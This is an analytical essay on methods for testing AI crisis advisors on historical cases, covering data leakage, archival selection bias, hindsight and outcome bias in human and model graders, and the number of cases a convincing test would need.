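|---|---|---|
| First | 30 January 2009 | −3.8% |
| Second | 27 February 2009 | −6.2% |
| Third | March 2009 | −6.3% |
| Later revision | Reported in 2014 | −8.3% |

An annual rate is the change that would result if the quarter's pace continued for a year. A rate of −3.8% means output fell by about 1.0% within the quarter, and −8.3% means it fell by about 2.1%. The first figures therefore showed less than half the decline that statisticians eventually found.

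In technical notes to the first estimate, the BEA (2009) warned that its source data were incomplete and subject to revision. Congress passed a large stimulus law in mid-February 2009, when −3.8% was still the official figure. An advisor asked how big that stimulus should be has to work from −3.8% and the warning attached to it. If it receives −8.3%, it may recommend a much larger package and look wiser than the economists of the time only because it has better data.

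The same problem affects scoring. A forecast of −4% misses the first estimate by 0.2 percentage points and the later one by 4.3. The evaluator should choose which estimate to score against before seeing any forecasts.

Data from before the crash need the same treatment. In her remarks on 16 September, Yellen referred to second-quarter growth, which statisticians had recently revised upwards. She doubted that the strength would last, but an evaluator who replaces the official figures of the time with today's numbers removes one of the best reasons officials had for staying calm.

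### Could the Fed have rescued Lehman?

Historians sometimes can't agree on what the options were. Bernanke and other Fed leaders have maintained that they had no legal authority to save Lehman because it lacked adequate collateral (assets pledged against a loan) for the money it needed. Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act governs this kind of emergency lending.

Laurence Ball, an economist at Johns Hopkins University, rejects this explanation in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers* (2016). He argues that the Fed had the authority and that legal doubts were not why it held back. In a passage quoted by Kling in *The Fed and Lehman*, he writes that the substantial record of deliberations before the bankruptcy contains no evidence that officials examined whether Lehman's collateral was adequate. According to VoxEU's summary of his case, *The Fed and Lehman Brothers*, political considerations were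 important, officials did not fully anticipate the damage, and Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson made the main decision although the authority belonged to the Fed.

Ball's finding about the record is strong evidence against an explanation officials gave afterwards. It isn't conclusive, since people in a hurry don't write down everything they discuss. The finding also doesn't settle what the law allowed, on which legal scholars disagree. Equitable Growth's *Lehman Brothers Once Again…* sides with those who think the Fed's discretion was extremely broad, but quotes the scholar Wallach, who calls the authority "vague" and "ambiguous".

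The package should contain the text of section 13(3), the Fed's rescue of the investment bank Bear Stearns earlier that year, and any legal advice that demonstrably existed before 15 September, so that the advisor's answer can reflect how uncertain the law is. The rescue of AIG can't serve as a precedent because it came after Lehman's failure. The evaluator shouldn't tell the advisor whether rescuing Lehman would be legal. Calling it illegal removes an option based on later testimony, and calling it legal accepts Ball's side of a dispute that began after the event.

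### Hindsight in genuine documents

The selection of documents given to a model can reveal the outcome even after an evaluator has removed every late document and restored every figure to its first published value. People who already knew the outcome chose which papers to keep, declassify, translate and put online.

The National Security Archive's 2013 collection, for example, contains 18 documents about Soviet nuclear weapons in Cuba, some in English for the first time. It exists because those weapons turned out to be there and to matter. Anniversaries also prompt releases. For the sixtieth, the National Security Archive (2022) posted new material almost daily, including a CIA reconnaissance map and the recollections of the Soviet commander in charge of the warheads. A crisis that ended quietly doesn't get this attention, and its documents are more likely to remain unpublished.

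Roberta Wohlstetter, an American historian of intelligence, explained why such a selection makes a problem too easy. Her book *Pearl Harbor* (1962) examines why the United States failed to foresee Japan's attack on Hawaii in December 1941, although it could read top-secret Japanese codes. The relevant intelligence was scattered among different agencies. She called the pieces that pointed to the attack "signals" and the mass of material that pointed elsewhere or nowhere "noise". In passages quoted in *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009), she concludes that the failure came from "a plethora of irrelevant" materials rather than a lack of relevant ones. Signals that later looked unequivocal were ambiguous at the time, and plenty of evidence supported the wrong interpretations.

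Suppose one week's traffic contained 5 reports pointing to Hawaii and 95 pointing to the Philippines, Siberia or nothing in particular. A historian who collects the papers "relevant to Pearl Harbor" might keep all 5 and add 5 others for context. Every document is authentic and correctly dated, but the share pointing to Hawaii has risen from 5% to 50%.

The presence of a document can be evidence even when its contents are not. If K means that a document is in the package, Bayes' rule gives

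odds of the outcome given K = prior odds × P(K | outcome) / P(K | no outcome).

Suppose a routine report on Hawaii's harbour has a 90% chance of being included in the package if Japan attacked Hawaii, and a 10% chance if it did not. Finding the report there multiplies the odds of an attack by nine. An advisor that initially put the probability of an attack at 5% should raise it to about 32%, and a second report chosen independently in the same way should raise it to 81%, even if neither report contains anything alarming. A model can be influenced by which subjects the package emphasizes without deliberately doing this calculation.

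Kennedy's Checklist for 27 October gives a better idea of what a real file contained. The Frog launcher took up a few lines. The briefing also covered street fighting near the American embassy in La Paz, a poll of British opinion and an urgent Venezuelan request for riot-control equipment, and it included a map of the fighting between China and India. It also reported that Khrushchev had not threatened to retaliate in Berlin, which bore directly on Kennedy's choice.

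Historians have trouble recovering this state of mind even for events they lived through. About three years after the missile crisis, Wohlstetter (1965) wrote in *Cuba and Pearl Harbor* that recalling the atmosphere of that autumn already seemed almost as difficult as recreating the weeks before Pearl Harbor.

### How to build the package

The evaluator should first choose a decision-maker and an hour, then record when each document was written, who had received it by that hour, and how it survived. Catalogue dates are not reliable enough for this. The CIA's online library gives the publication date of Supplement 7 as 27 October 1996, so an automatic filter would exclude a report that analysts had finished on the morning in question. The way documents are filed can also lead an evaluator to include one written too late. The CIA arranged its published volume of missile-crisis documents by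 subject date, so a paper from February 1963 about events in September 1962 appears among the September papers.

For a package representing what Kennedy had at 4 p.m. on 27 October, part of the log might look like this.

| Document | Written | Had Kennedy received it? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| President's Intelligence Checklist | 27 October | Very probably, as his daily briefing | Include in full |
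| Supplement 7 | 2 a.m., 27 October | Not established | Label as held by the government |
| Record of the 4 p.m. meeting | After the meeting | No | Exclude |
| Dobrynin's cable | Late that night | No | Exclude |
| CIA crisis memorandum | 28 October | No | Exclude |
| Memoir of the Soviet warhead commander | Early 1990s | No | Exclude |

Next, the evaluator should leave the irrelevant material in. The best sources are those that came out every day regardless of what happened, such as intelligence briefings, embassy summaries and newspapers. The evaluator can include every issue from the preceding two weeks, or a random sample if that is too much to read. Picking only the interesting issues would reintroduce selection by hindsight. Some irrelevant material was never kept, so even a careful package will probably be easier to interpret than what the decision-makers faced.

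The evaluator should also keep errors made at the time. The CIA warns that officials wrote many of the crisis documents in a hurry, and that McCone's memorandum of 19 October confuses the days of the week. That slip is harmless, but the low troop estimates and the misidentified cruise missiles helped make the decision hard. The evaluator should correct errors that archivists or transcribers introduced later. One transcribed Soviet cable, for instance, orders the tactical warheads home on 20 November 1962, a day or two before Moscow decided to withdraw them. The National Security Archive suspects a wrong date, and thinks the cable probably led Gribkov to say that the warheads had left by then.

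Someone then has to retype the documents, because the scans carry traces of their later history. Each page of the Checklist is marked as approved for release in 2015, from which a model can infer that the United States still had a functioning government 53 years after the crisis. Censors have blanked out parts of the Checklist, and the record of the 4 p.m. meeting still lacks several lines of what McNamara and Taylor said about military plans. The evaluator should mark these gaps rather than fill them from memoirs, and should remember that Kennedy knew more on these points than the advisor will.

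Finally, a second historian who had no part in choosing the documents should audit the package. For each statement, including those in any background notes, the auditor asks for evidence that the named person could have known it at the named hour. Because the auditor also knows how the crisis ended, they are likely to be better at catching facts that only became known later than at noticing bias in the choice of documents. A time-sliced model can help detect that bias. The evaluator asks it to forecast the outcome from the chosen package and, separately, from a random sample of the same archives. If the forecasts from the chosen package are substantially closer to what happened, the historians should review how they chose the documents.

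## How can advice be graded by people who know how it turned out?

Even when the information package is clean, the people who grade the advisor's memo know how the crisis ended, and this can distort their grades in two ways. People tend to judge an outcome more foreseeable once they know it (hindsight bias), and they tend to judge a decision by how it turned out (outcome bias). Suppose an advisor recommends the blockade of Cuba but puts the chance of war at 30%. Hindsight bias may lead a grader to dismiss the 30% as alarmist, while outcome bias may lead the same grader to mark the recommendation highly because there was no war.

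### Estimating what was foreseeable

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the original 1975 paper, describes the classic experiments on hindsight. Students in Israel read passages of about 150 words, each with four possible endings. The passages covered a British war against the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967, and two patients in psychotherapy. Fischhoff didn't tell one group of students which ending had happened. He told each of the other four groups that a different ending had happened, so three of the four were given a false one. Everyone then estimated the probability of each ending from the information in the passage.

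The table shows the average estimates for the Gurkha war.

| Ending | Students given no ending | Students told this ending was true |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (what happened) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

In all 24 comparisons across six versions of the experiment, students who believed an ending judged it more likely than other students did, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. False endings had this effect as well as true ones.

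The ending also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed the British had won rated this fact's relevance at 5.78 out of 7 on average, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11. Graders often judge a memo by whether it picked out the most important evidence, and this result suggests that their judgment will depend on what they know about the ending.

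Raising an estimate after learning the ending can be reasonable, because the ending may reveal something about the situation. To rule out this explanation, Fischhoff's second experiment gave 80 other students an ending and asked them to answer as they would have if they had not known it. The correct answers were therefore the estimates of students who really didn't know. Those told to ignore the ending still overestimated its probability by 9.2 points on average, which was not significantly less than the 10.8 points in the first experiment. In a third experiment, 94 students tried to predict the answers of people who didn't know the ending, and overestimated by 8.7 points.

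FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, records one successful attempt to repeat these experiments and two failures. The successful attempt repeated the second experiment with 890 people. The report of one failure, from 2025, concludes that the original has low replicability. The size of Fischhoff's effect is therefore uncertain, but experiments with other designs also show that outcomes affect judgments of what was foreseeable. Kneer and Skoczeń's *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* reports ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 participants. People thought harm had been more probable when it had occurred, and were therefore more willing to call the person responsible negligent.

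Professional training doesn't remove hindsight bias. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises an experiment in which judges who knew the outcome of a criminal case considered the harm more foreseeable, and found the defendant negligent more often, than judges who didn't. Warning people about the bias has little effect, so adding a warning to the grading instructions won't fix it.

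### Judging the decision by its result

Two graders could agree that a blockade carried a 10% risk of war and still mark the advice differently because only one knows that war didn't follow. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) isolated this effect by stating the probabilities, so the outcome gave no further information about the quality of the decision.

In Baron and Hershey's first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose a heart operation that kills 8% of patients but would relieve pain and add five years to the patient's life expectancy. The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died. Across all seven matched pairs of cases, the students rated successful decisions 0.70 higher. Baron and Hershey later asked eight of the students whether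 outcomes should count. Seven said no, but as a group those seven had rated successful decisions significantly higher.

The students may have suspected that the physician knew more than the description said. Baron and Hershey therefore asked 40 people to rate decisions about gambles settled by a fair roulette wheel, on a scale from −30 to 30. In one case, a man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. When he gambled, his decision averaged 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the $200, it averaged 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. The gamble's result affected the rating even when he had turned the gamble down, though he could not have known the result when he chose.

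Another of their experiments resembles choosing an advisor. They asked 111 students to imagine that another student would pick a deck of cards for both of them, with a red card winning each of them $20. An ordinary deck had equal numbers of red and black cards, and a mystery deck had an unknown mix. In two versions, the other student tried the mystery deck and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching makes sense after drawing a black card, which suggests that the mystery deck contains fewer red ones, but not after drawing a red card. Participants nevertheless preferred the student who won both draws, even though that student had made the worse decision. After two wins, 13 became more willing to let the student choose for them again and 1 became less willing. After two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

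Later evidence for outcome bias is stronger than for Fischhoff's original result. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the first experiment with 692 people and found the effect again. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of more than 2,000 people, also used the heart operation, and people rated the decision 1.66 on average after a success and 0.88 after a death. The fatal operation appears to have had the lower stated risk, 2% instead of 8%, which should if anything have raised its rating. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) reports that researchers have also found outcome bias in business decisions and in ratings of football players.

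### When the grader is a language model

Evaluators who need to mark thousands of memos will probably use a language model, but current models are trained on the same histories that the human experts have read. Published tests of model graders mostly measure other faults. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) covers twelve biases, including a preference for longer answers, but not the effect of knowing an outcome. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists a related fault called "fallacy oversight", in which a model ignores errors in the reasoning and grades only whether the final result is right. A grader with this fault would give full marks to a badly argued memo that happened to recommend the blockade.

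The most relevant recent experiment, *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026), tested eleven current models on 256 invented tasks. Each task offered two tools, and a log of at least 180 runs for each showed that one was more reliable. The model read about an earlier run in which an agent had chosen the more reliable tool but the tool had failed by chance. It then wrote a lesson for future runs. A fresh copy of the model, with access to the log and told of the failure, chose a tool for the next run. It chose the less reliable tool 11.6% of the time when it also had the lesson, and 0.4% of the time when it had an irrelevant note instead.

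The chance failure clearly affected the next choice in six models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7. In the other five, which included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, any effect was below 10 percentage points. When Nakayashiki told the models to judge whether the decision had been sound given what was known beforehand, and added that a single outcome does not settle this, the rate of bad choices fell from 11.6% to 7.5%. The failure also had much less effect when the log included a statement that failures were independent of each other, which suggests that some models had reasonably treated the failure as a sign of a continuing fault.

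Writing a lesson is different from grading a memo, and the opposite error did not appear, since a lucky success with the worse tool had almost no measurable effect through the lesson. Some more direct evidence comes from earlier work that Nakayashiki cites, in which language models repeated a study of legal responsibility and showed much larger hindsight effects than people did. Those models are now several generations old, so an evaluator should measure the bias in whichever model will do the grading.

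Telling a model to disregard what it knows may move its answers further from the ones it would give without that knowledge. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) tested two models on decisions such as whether to approve a loan, with and without the applicant's race and gender. On a log-odds scale, GPT-4.1's answers with those details differed from its answers without them by 3.85 on average. The difference grew to 4.64 when the researchers told it to ignore the details, and to 9.24 when they asked what it would have decided if it hadn't known them.

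Asking a fresh copy of the model that has never seen the details avoids the problem. Christian and Mazor didn't test knowledge of outcomes, but the same method should work for an invented crisis or one that began after the grader's training, since the evaluator can leave out the ending. The method fails for Cuba because every copy of a current model knows the ending, and the existing time-sliced models are too weak to grade a strategic memo.

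### The option nobody took

Even a grader free of both biases could see the result of only the option that was chosen. The peace that followed Kennedy's blockade doesn't show what an air strike would have caused, or even that the blockade was low-risk.

Suppose the true chance of nuclear war was 10% under a blockade and 30% after an air strike, and the options were otherwise equally good. The blockade is then the better choice. But if the outcomes of the two options are independent, there is a 7% chance (10% × 70%) that the blockade leads to war when a strike would have avoided it. Historians writing after such a war would probably blame the president for not bombing the missile sites.

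The peaceful outcome is also weak evidence about the risk Kennedy took. A grader might start out thinking it equally likely that the blockade carried a 5% or a 30% risk of war, which would give peace a 95% or a 70% chance. By Bayes' rule, learning that there was no war raises the probability that the risk was 5% from 50% to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.70), or about 58%. Fischhoff made the same point about the whole decade. The absence of a thermonuclear war in the 1960s rules out an estimate that its chance was 100%, but not an estimate of zero, 7% or 98.6%.

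Documents released later may reveal more about the risk than the outcome does. For example, a Soviet submarine near the blockade line carried a nuclear torpedo, which is a reason to think the blockade was more dangerous than it looked. An evaluator can use such facts to estimate the risk, but shouldn't mark an advisor down for missing something no one in Washington knew.

Later discoveries about the rejected option can also distort grades. The 1992 disclosure of the tactical warheads, for example, made an attack on Cuba look far more dangerous. In Baron and Hershey's gambles, people judged a safe choice more favorably when the rejected gamble would have lost. Graders may likewise give extra credit to Kennedy, and to any advisor who agreed with him, for avoiding a danger neither knew about.

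### What an evaluator can grade

One response is to grade only the forecasts. A program can calculate a Brier score from the forecasts and the outcomes, so neither bias affects the marking. Hindsight can still influence which questions the evaluator asks, though taking the questions from documents of the time reduces this. The greater weakness is that the score doesn't measure the quality of the recommendation, so an advisor could score very well on forecasts of Soviet behaviour and never think of a blockade.

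Conditional forecasts on the option actually taken are closer to advice. The evaluator can ask whether, if Kennedy orders a blockade, Soviet ships will try to cross the line, Khrushchev will retaliate in Berlin, or the missiles will leave Cuba by the end of the year. These questions test whether the advisor understands how an action leads to a result, and a single crisis can supply several of them, although their answers are connected. But they do not test how well the advisor compares options. Suppose two advisors both put the risk of war under a blockade at 10%, but one puts the risk after a strike at 5% and the other at 40%. They would get identical scores and could recommend opposite courses of action.

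To grade the recommendation itself, people or models must apply a rubric, a written list of what good advice should contain. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) replayed 300 past medical cases in stages to AI systems, which made decisions using only the evidence available at each stage. A language model was given the final diagnosis, but not the identity of the system it was grading, and marked every decision using rubrics written by physicians. It marked whether a decision was medically valid separately from how much harm it could have caused.

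The grader's instructions included four rules against hindsight:

- It had to judge each decision on the evidence available at that stage.
- It had to accept any medically defensible alternative.
- It could not penalise a system for missing the diagnosis before the evidence supported it.
- It could record moderate or severe potential harm only if there was a credible consequence for that patient.

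Grading only the final diagnosis would have missed many potentially harmful decisions. In the cases from one hospital, 55.2% of the runs that ended in an acceptable diagnosis included at least one decision with moderate or severe potential harm. In the two other sets of cases, the figures were 76.2% and 39.6%. An advisor that reached the right answer on Cuba could likewise have proposed a reckless step along the way.

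Chen and colleagues had clinicians mark a sample of the same decisions and used their marks to correct the overall rates. The model and the clinicians disagreed most about potential harm, which is what a president would care about most. But the clinicians also knew the final diagnosis, so even if they had agreed with the model completely, both could have had the same hindsight bias.

Crisis memos would be better graded by people who don't know the ending, using a rubric written from the information package alone. This is possible with obscure or well-disguised cases but not with the Cuban missile crisis. Experts who don't know the outcome can also make the same mistake as each other. Most of Kennedy's advisers wanted air strikes, and a panel drawn from them might have marked down a memo that recommended anything milder. The rubric should therefore reward features such as a serious estimate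 of how the other side would retaliate, rather than a particular choice. Even then, the evaluator is assuming that memos with these features lead to better decisions.

Another standard is the advice given at the time, such as the Joint Chiefs' call on 27 October for an air strike and invasion. An evaluator could rewrite the Chiefs' advice and the AI advisor's in the same format and ask graders which is better, without saying who wrote which. The Chiefs did not know the outcome, so the comparison shows what capable people could do with the information they had. But graders who know the ending will tend to prefer whichever memo is closer to the blockade, and a current model may win because it has learned from sixty years of writing about the crisis. If both memos recommend the same option, graders have no reason to favour one because of the ending, but the test no longer covers the choice between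 options.

The most informative method is to apply Fischhoff's design to the graders. The evaluator gives them all the same memo about an unfamiliar or invented crisis, and randomly tells some that it ended peacefully, some that it ended in war, and others nothing about the ending. Suppose the memo averages 7.0 out of 10 with the peaceful ending and 5.8 with the war. The ending accounts for the 1.2-point difference, because everything else is the same. The evaluator can then drop the graders or models that react most strongly to the ending, or rely on those who weren't given one. With model graders, it is easy to repeat this many times using fresh copies.

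False endings work only if graders can believe them. Fischhoff chose events familiar enough for students to reason about but obscure enough that they wouldn't know what had happened. Nobody will believe that the Cuban missile crisis ended in nuclear war, and disguising the crisis enough to hide its identity may remove details that good advice depends on. The bias may also differ in size between obscure cases and a famous one, whose ending graders have known for most of their lives. The evaluator can therefore measure the bias most easily in obscure cases, where it probably matters least. For Cuba, forecast scores deserve more weight than anyone's opinion of the recommendation.

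### When outcomes are fair evidence

Ignoring outcomes altogether would be a mistake. Baron and Hershey accept that when a grader knows little about what the decision-maker knew, a bad outcome is a reasonable sign of a bad decision, which is why governments investigate space-shuttle accidents. This argument is weaker in a backtest because the grader can read the whole information package.

A better argument for grading by outcomes applies to AI advisors. If an advisor reasons better than the people grading it, they may mark its best advice as wrong, and a rubric would only measure how far it agrees with them. Outcomes don't depend on the graders' understanding. Luck tends to average out over many cases, so an advisor whose recommendations regularly end well probably has good judgment, even if nobody can follow its reasons.

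Grading advice by its outcomes is difficult because it takes many cases. Suppose one advisor's recommendations end badly 10% of the time and another's 20%, which would be a very large difference in quality. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standards, an evaluator would need about 200 independent decisions for each advisor, with a known result for every recommendation. Historical records provide a result only when the leader did what the advisor recommends. If that happens half the time, the number of crises needed rises to about 400.

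The cases in which the advisor and the leader agree may also be the easy ones, which are weak evidence of the advisor's judgment in hard cases. Leakage is also a problem, because a model that remembers which choices ended well can recommend those. When two advisors disagree about what to do in a crisis, we know the result of at most one recommendation, even though these cases would best show which advisor is better.

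## How many crises would a convincing test need?

A test that grades forecasts needs fewer cases than one that grades recommendations by their results, but it needs far more than a handful of famous crises. Suppose an evaluator asks an advisor one yes-or-no question about each of 20 crises. Someone answering by coin toss would get 15 or more right about 2% of the time, and 14 or more about 6% of the time. By the usual 5% standard, the advisor would therefore need at least 15 right answers to be distinguished from chance.

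Even an advisor that scores 15 out of 20 could be barely better than a coin flip or very good. The 95% confidence interval, the range of long-run accuracy reasonably compatible with that score, runs from about 53% to 89%. The test also fails many good advisors, since one that is right 75% of the time in the long run has a 38% chance of scoring below 15.

Choosing between two advisors takes more cases. Suppose one is right 75% of the time and the other 60%, and the evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (the test's power) at the 5% level. The number of cases needed for each advisor is roughly

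n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.60 × 0.40) / (0.75 − 0.60)² ≈ 150,

where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many cases.

If the advisors face different crises, the evaluator needs 300 in all. Giving both advisors the same crises reduces this, because some crises are easy for everyone and some are hard for everyone, and a direct comparison cancels that out. Suppose 100 shared crises turn out like this:

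| | Second advisor right | Second advisor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First advisor right | 55 | 20 |
| First advisor wrong | 5 | 20 |

As before, the first advisor is right on 75 of 100 crises and the second on 60. Only the 25 crises on which one was right and the other wrong help to tell them apart, and the first advisor was right on 20 of those. If the two usually differ in this way, about 85 shared crises are enough. If their mistakes are unrelated, they would differ on about 45 crises in every 100, and the saving would be smaller because the evaluator would need about 155 shared crises.

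### Ten questions about one crisis

Asking ten questions about each of the 20 crises would give 200 answers, but they would provide less evidence than 200 independent ones. In the Cuban missile crisis, for example, how far Khrushchev is willing to go affects whether Soviet ships stop at the blockade line, whether the missiles leave Cuba and whether he retaliates in Berlin. An advisor that misjudges him will probably get several of these questions wrong.

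If *m* is the number of questions per crisis and ρ is the correlation between the advisor's results on two questions about the same crisis, the answers are worth

total answers / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, that is 200 / 3.7, or about 54. The 0.3 is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it. A correlation of 0.1 would make the answers worth 105, and 0.6 would make them worth 31.

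Asking more questions about the same crises soon stops helping. At a correlation of 0.3 between answers about the same crisis, a hundred questions about each of the 20 crises would give 2,000 answers, equivalent to about 65 independent ones, and no number of questions could raise that above 67. Adding another 20 crises with ten questions each would double the original equivalent of 54 independent answers to 108.

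Forecasters can also gain by gambling when questions are related. Paleka and colleagues imagine a series of coin tosses that share a hidden bias, which is equally likely to be a two-thirds chance of heads or a two-thirds chance of tails. The honest forecast for each toss is 50%, which always gives a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). A forecaster who assumes the bias is towards heads scores about 0.22 if that is right and 0.33 if it is wrong. When many advisors compete on such questions, the winner is likely to be one that gambled and got lucky. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing on several separate periods, each with its own as-of date, so that one lucky guess can't decide the result.

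### Where the cases could come from

The International Crisis Behavior Project's *Version 16* (2025), compiled by political scientists, covers 512 international crises between 1918 and 2021. It has 1,131 entries for "crisis actors", meaning states that were in crisis during one of them.

Brecher and Wilkenfeld (2003), in *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918–2001*, count a state as being in crisis when its top decision-makers perceive a threat to basic values, a limited time to respond and a high probability of military hostilities. This definition suits a backtest because a crisis can qualify however it ended, although the researchers who judge what leaders perceived do know the ending.

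The crises aren't all independent. The dataset lists 39 protracted conflicts, such as those between India and Pakistan or over the Taiwan Strait, and each can produce several crises with the same opponents and much the same issues.

Far fewer crises have the documents a test needs. The best guide is the *Supporting Information for "Informing the Leader"*, an appendix to a study of American presidents and their advisers. It lists 61 occasions between 1953 and 1979 when the United States had an opportunity to use force. For 58 of them, the study's archive contains texts from the time, drawn largely from the government's published documentary history. The appendix also reports a check of that history against presidential library catalogues for six of the crises. Of about 58 relevant documents that reached the president, 49 had been published.

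The archive has an average of only 3,442 words from advisers for each of these 58 crises. To turn them into finished packages, a historian would have to add the intelligence reports, the cables and the irrelevant material. Fifteen of the 61 occasions concern Vietnam, Laos or Cambodia, so the list contains fewer independent cases than it appears to.

There appears to be no comparable count for other governments. The 2003 codebook includes a variable for whether the coders used documents, but not for whether a full file exists. A small first step would be to have historians check what survives for 60 crises drawn at random from the 512. That would estimate the share of usable cases to within about 12 percentage points.

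For tests of financial advice, *Systemic Banking Crises Database* (Laeven and Valencia, 2026) lists 164 banking crises between 1970 and 2025, including borderline cases. A crisis normally qualifies if the banking system shows significant distress and the government responds with at least three of six measures, such as nationalising important banks or guaranteeing their debts. Very severe losses are enough on their own. The database records when each crisis began, what the government did and what it cost, but not what officials knew beforehand. It gives some dates only to the year, which is too vague for an as-of date. Many of the crises also share a cause with others. For example, the fall in oil prices that began in late 2014 hit Angola, Chad and Azerbaijan.

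### The crises that nobody remembers

Crises become famous because they go badly, as in 2008, or nearly do, as in 1962. If a government settles a dispute early, few people write about it, and it may never appear on a list of crises.

In March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in the United States, and Credit Suisse failed in Switzerland. Laeven and Valencia's banking database excludes both countries' troubles because the authorities acted quickly and kept them from spreading. Emergency lending in Switzerland reached 4.5% of the banking system's liabilities, just below the 5% that counts as extensive. Excluding such cases makes sense for studying systemic crises, but a test based on the database would omit some of the best examples of good crisis management.

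Political scientists have tried to fill the same gap for international disputes. *Near crises in world politics* (Iakhnis and James, 2019) lists 86 cases between 1918 and 2015 that never became full crises. In each case, leaders perceived a threat and a limited time to respond, but not a heightened risk of fighting. One is the dispute after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in 1960. Researchers began by searching the news month by month, so disputes that officials settled without publicity are probably still missing.

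Choosing cases by their outcome can reverse the ranking of two advisors. Suppose 10% of all serious disputes lead to war, but an evaluator picks well-known disputes, half of which led to war. One advisor always puts the chance of war at 10% and another always says 50%. Over all disputes, their average Brier scores (lower is better) are 0.09 and 0.25. On the well-known disputes, the first scores 0.41 and the second still scores 0.25, so the evaluator would choose the second. A set of only famous near misses would instead favor any advisor that always expects peace.

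### Questions that give away the answer

A random sample of crises doesn't help if someone who knows the outcomes writes the questions. Paleka and colleagues examined two datasets in which language models had turned news articles into questions that someone might have asked before the event. News reports mostly cover things that happened, and the questions repeat their details. A question in one dataset was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would think to ask this unless it had happened, so a forecaster who knows how the questions were made can safely answer "yes". Paleka and colleagues judge that more than 90% of the questions in that dataset are too specific in this way, though they admit the estimate is subjective.

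They then measured how much the questions' wording reveals about the answers. They trained a small language model from 2021 on some of the questions and tested it on later ones, without news articles. It got over 80% of the yes-or-no questions right, where always giving the same answer would have scored 50%. On questions that people wrote before the events on the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, it scored only 55% and 59%, respectively.

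Questions missing from the dataset also matter. If a company closes in early 2025, journalists stop writing about it, so a question about its revenue that autumn is unlikely to be included. Someone in 2024 could reasonably have asked that question, and the right answer is zero. Adding a slightly altered version of each question with the opposite answer is a partial remedy, but Paleka and colleagues found that the resulting questions were still unnaturally specific.

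A historian writing questions about Cuba could easily make the same mistake. Someone would be unlikely to ask on 16 October, "Will the United States secretly promise to remove its missiles from Turkey?" unless they knew that it did. A safer method is to ask the same questions about every crisis. The International Crisis Behavior dataset already records whether each crisis involved violence, whether it ended in a formal agreement, and whether the same adversaries had another crisis within five years. An evaluator could turn these variables into standard questions and use the dataset's coding as the answers. These questions are less interesting than ones tailored to Cuba, but their wording doesn't reveal what happened there.

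### The best of fifty prompts

Developers usually test an advisor more than once, adjusting its instructions between runs and keeping the version that scores best. This can produce a high score even when the advisor has no skill.

Suppose a developer tries 50 prompts on the same 20 yes-or-no cases, and every prompt is worthless, so each answer has a 50% chance of being right. The standard deviation of a prompt's score is √(0.25/20), or about 11.2 percentage points. The best of 50 independent results is on average about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, or about 25 points. So the best prompt will typically get 15 out of 20, or 75%, which is the score that was supposed to rule out coin-tossing. On 20 new cases, the same prompt would get about 10 right.

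Finance researchers call this problem backtest overfitting. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, analyse it using the Sharpe ratio, which is a strategy's average return above that of a safe investment, divided by how much the return varies. If a researcher tests ten strategies whose true Sharpe ratio is zero on one year of data, the best is expected to show a ratio of 1.57. With five years of data, the expected best ratio reaches 1 after 45 such strategies. Since analysts seldom report how many strategies they tried, investors can't tell how much of a good result is luck.

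Both calculations assume that the attempts are independent. Fifty versions of one prompt will give many of the same answers, so the inflation would be smaller in practice. A larger test also reduces the inflation. With 150 cases, the best of 50 worthless prompts would average about 59%.

The usual defence is to hold back some cases and use them only for the final test. Bailey and colleagues warn that this can fail, because a developer who keeps checking new versions against the held-back cases ends up choosing versions that do well on those cases too. They praise Leinweber and Sisk, who presented an investment strategy at a conference and promised to publish, six months later, its results on data that didn't yet exist.

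Historical cases can't offer the same protection because whoever writes the prompt already knows how they ended. A prompt that tells the advisor to distrust generals who promise an easy air strike may have been written with Cuba in mind, even if the developer never ran it on Cuba.

### What a large study of experts could establish

The best-known test of expert political forecasting was far larger than anything that exists for historical crises. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) reports that Philip Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts, or roughly 100 each. The project ran for almost 20 years, according to Collins's *Expert Political Judgment*. Participants rated the likelihood of each of three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election.

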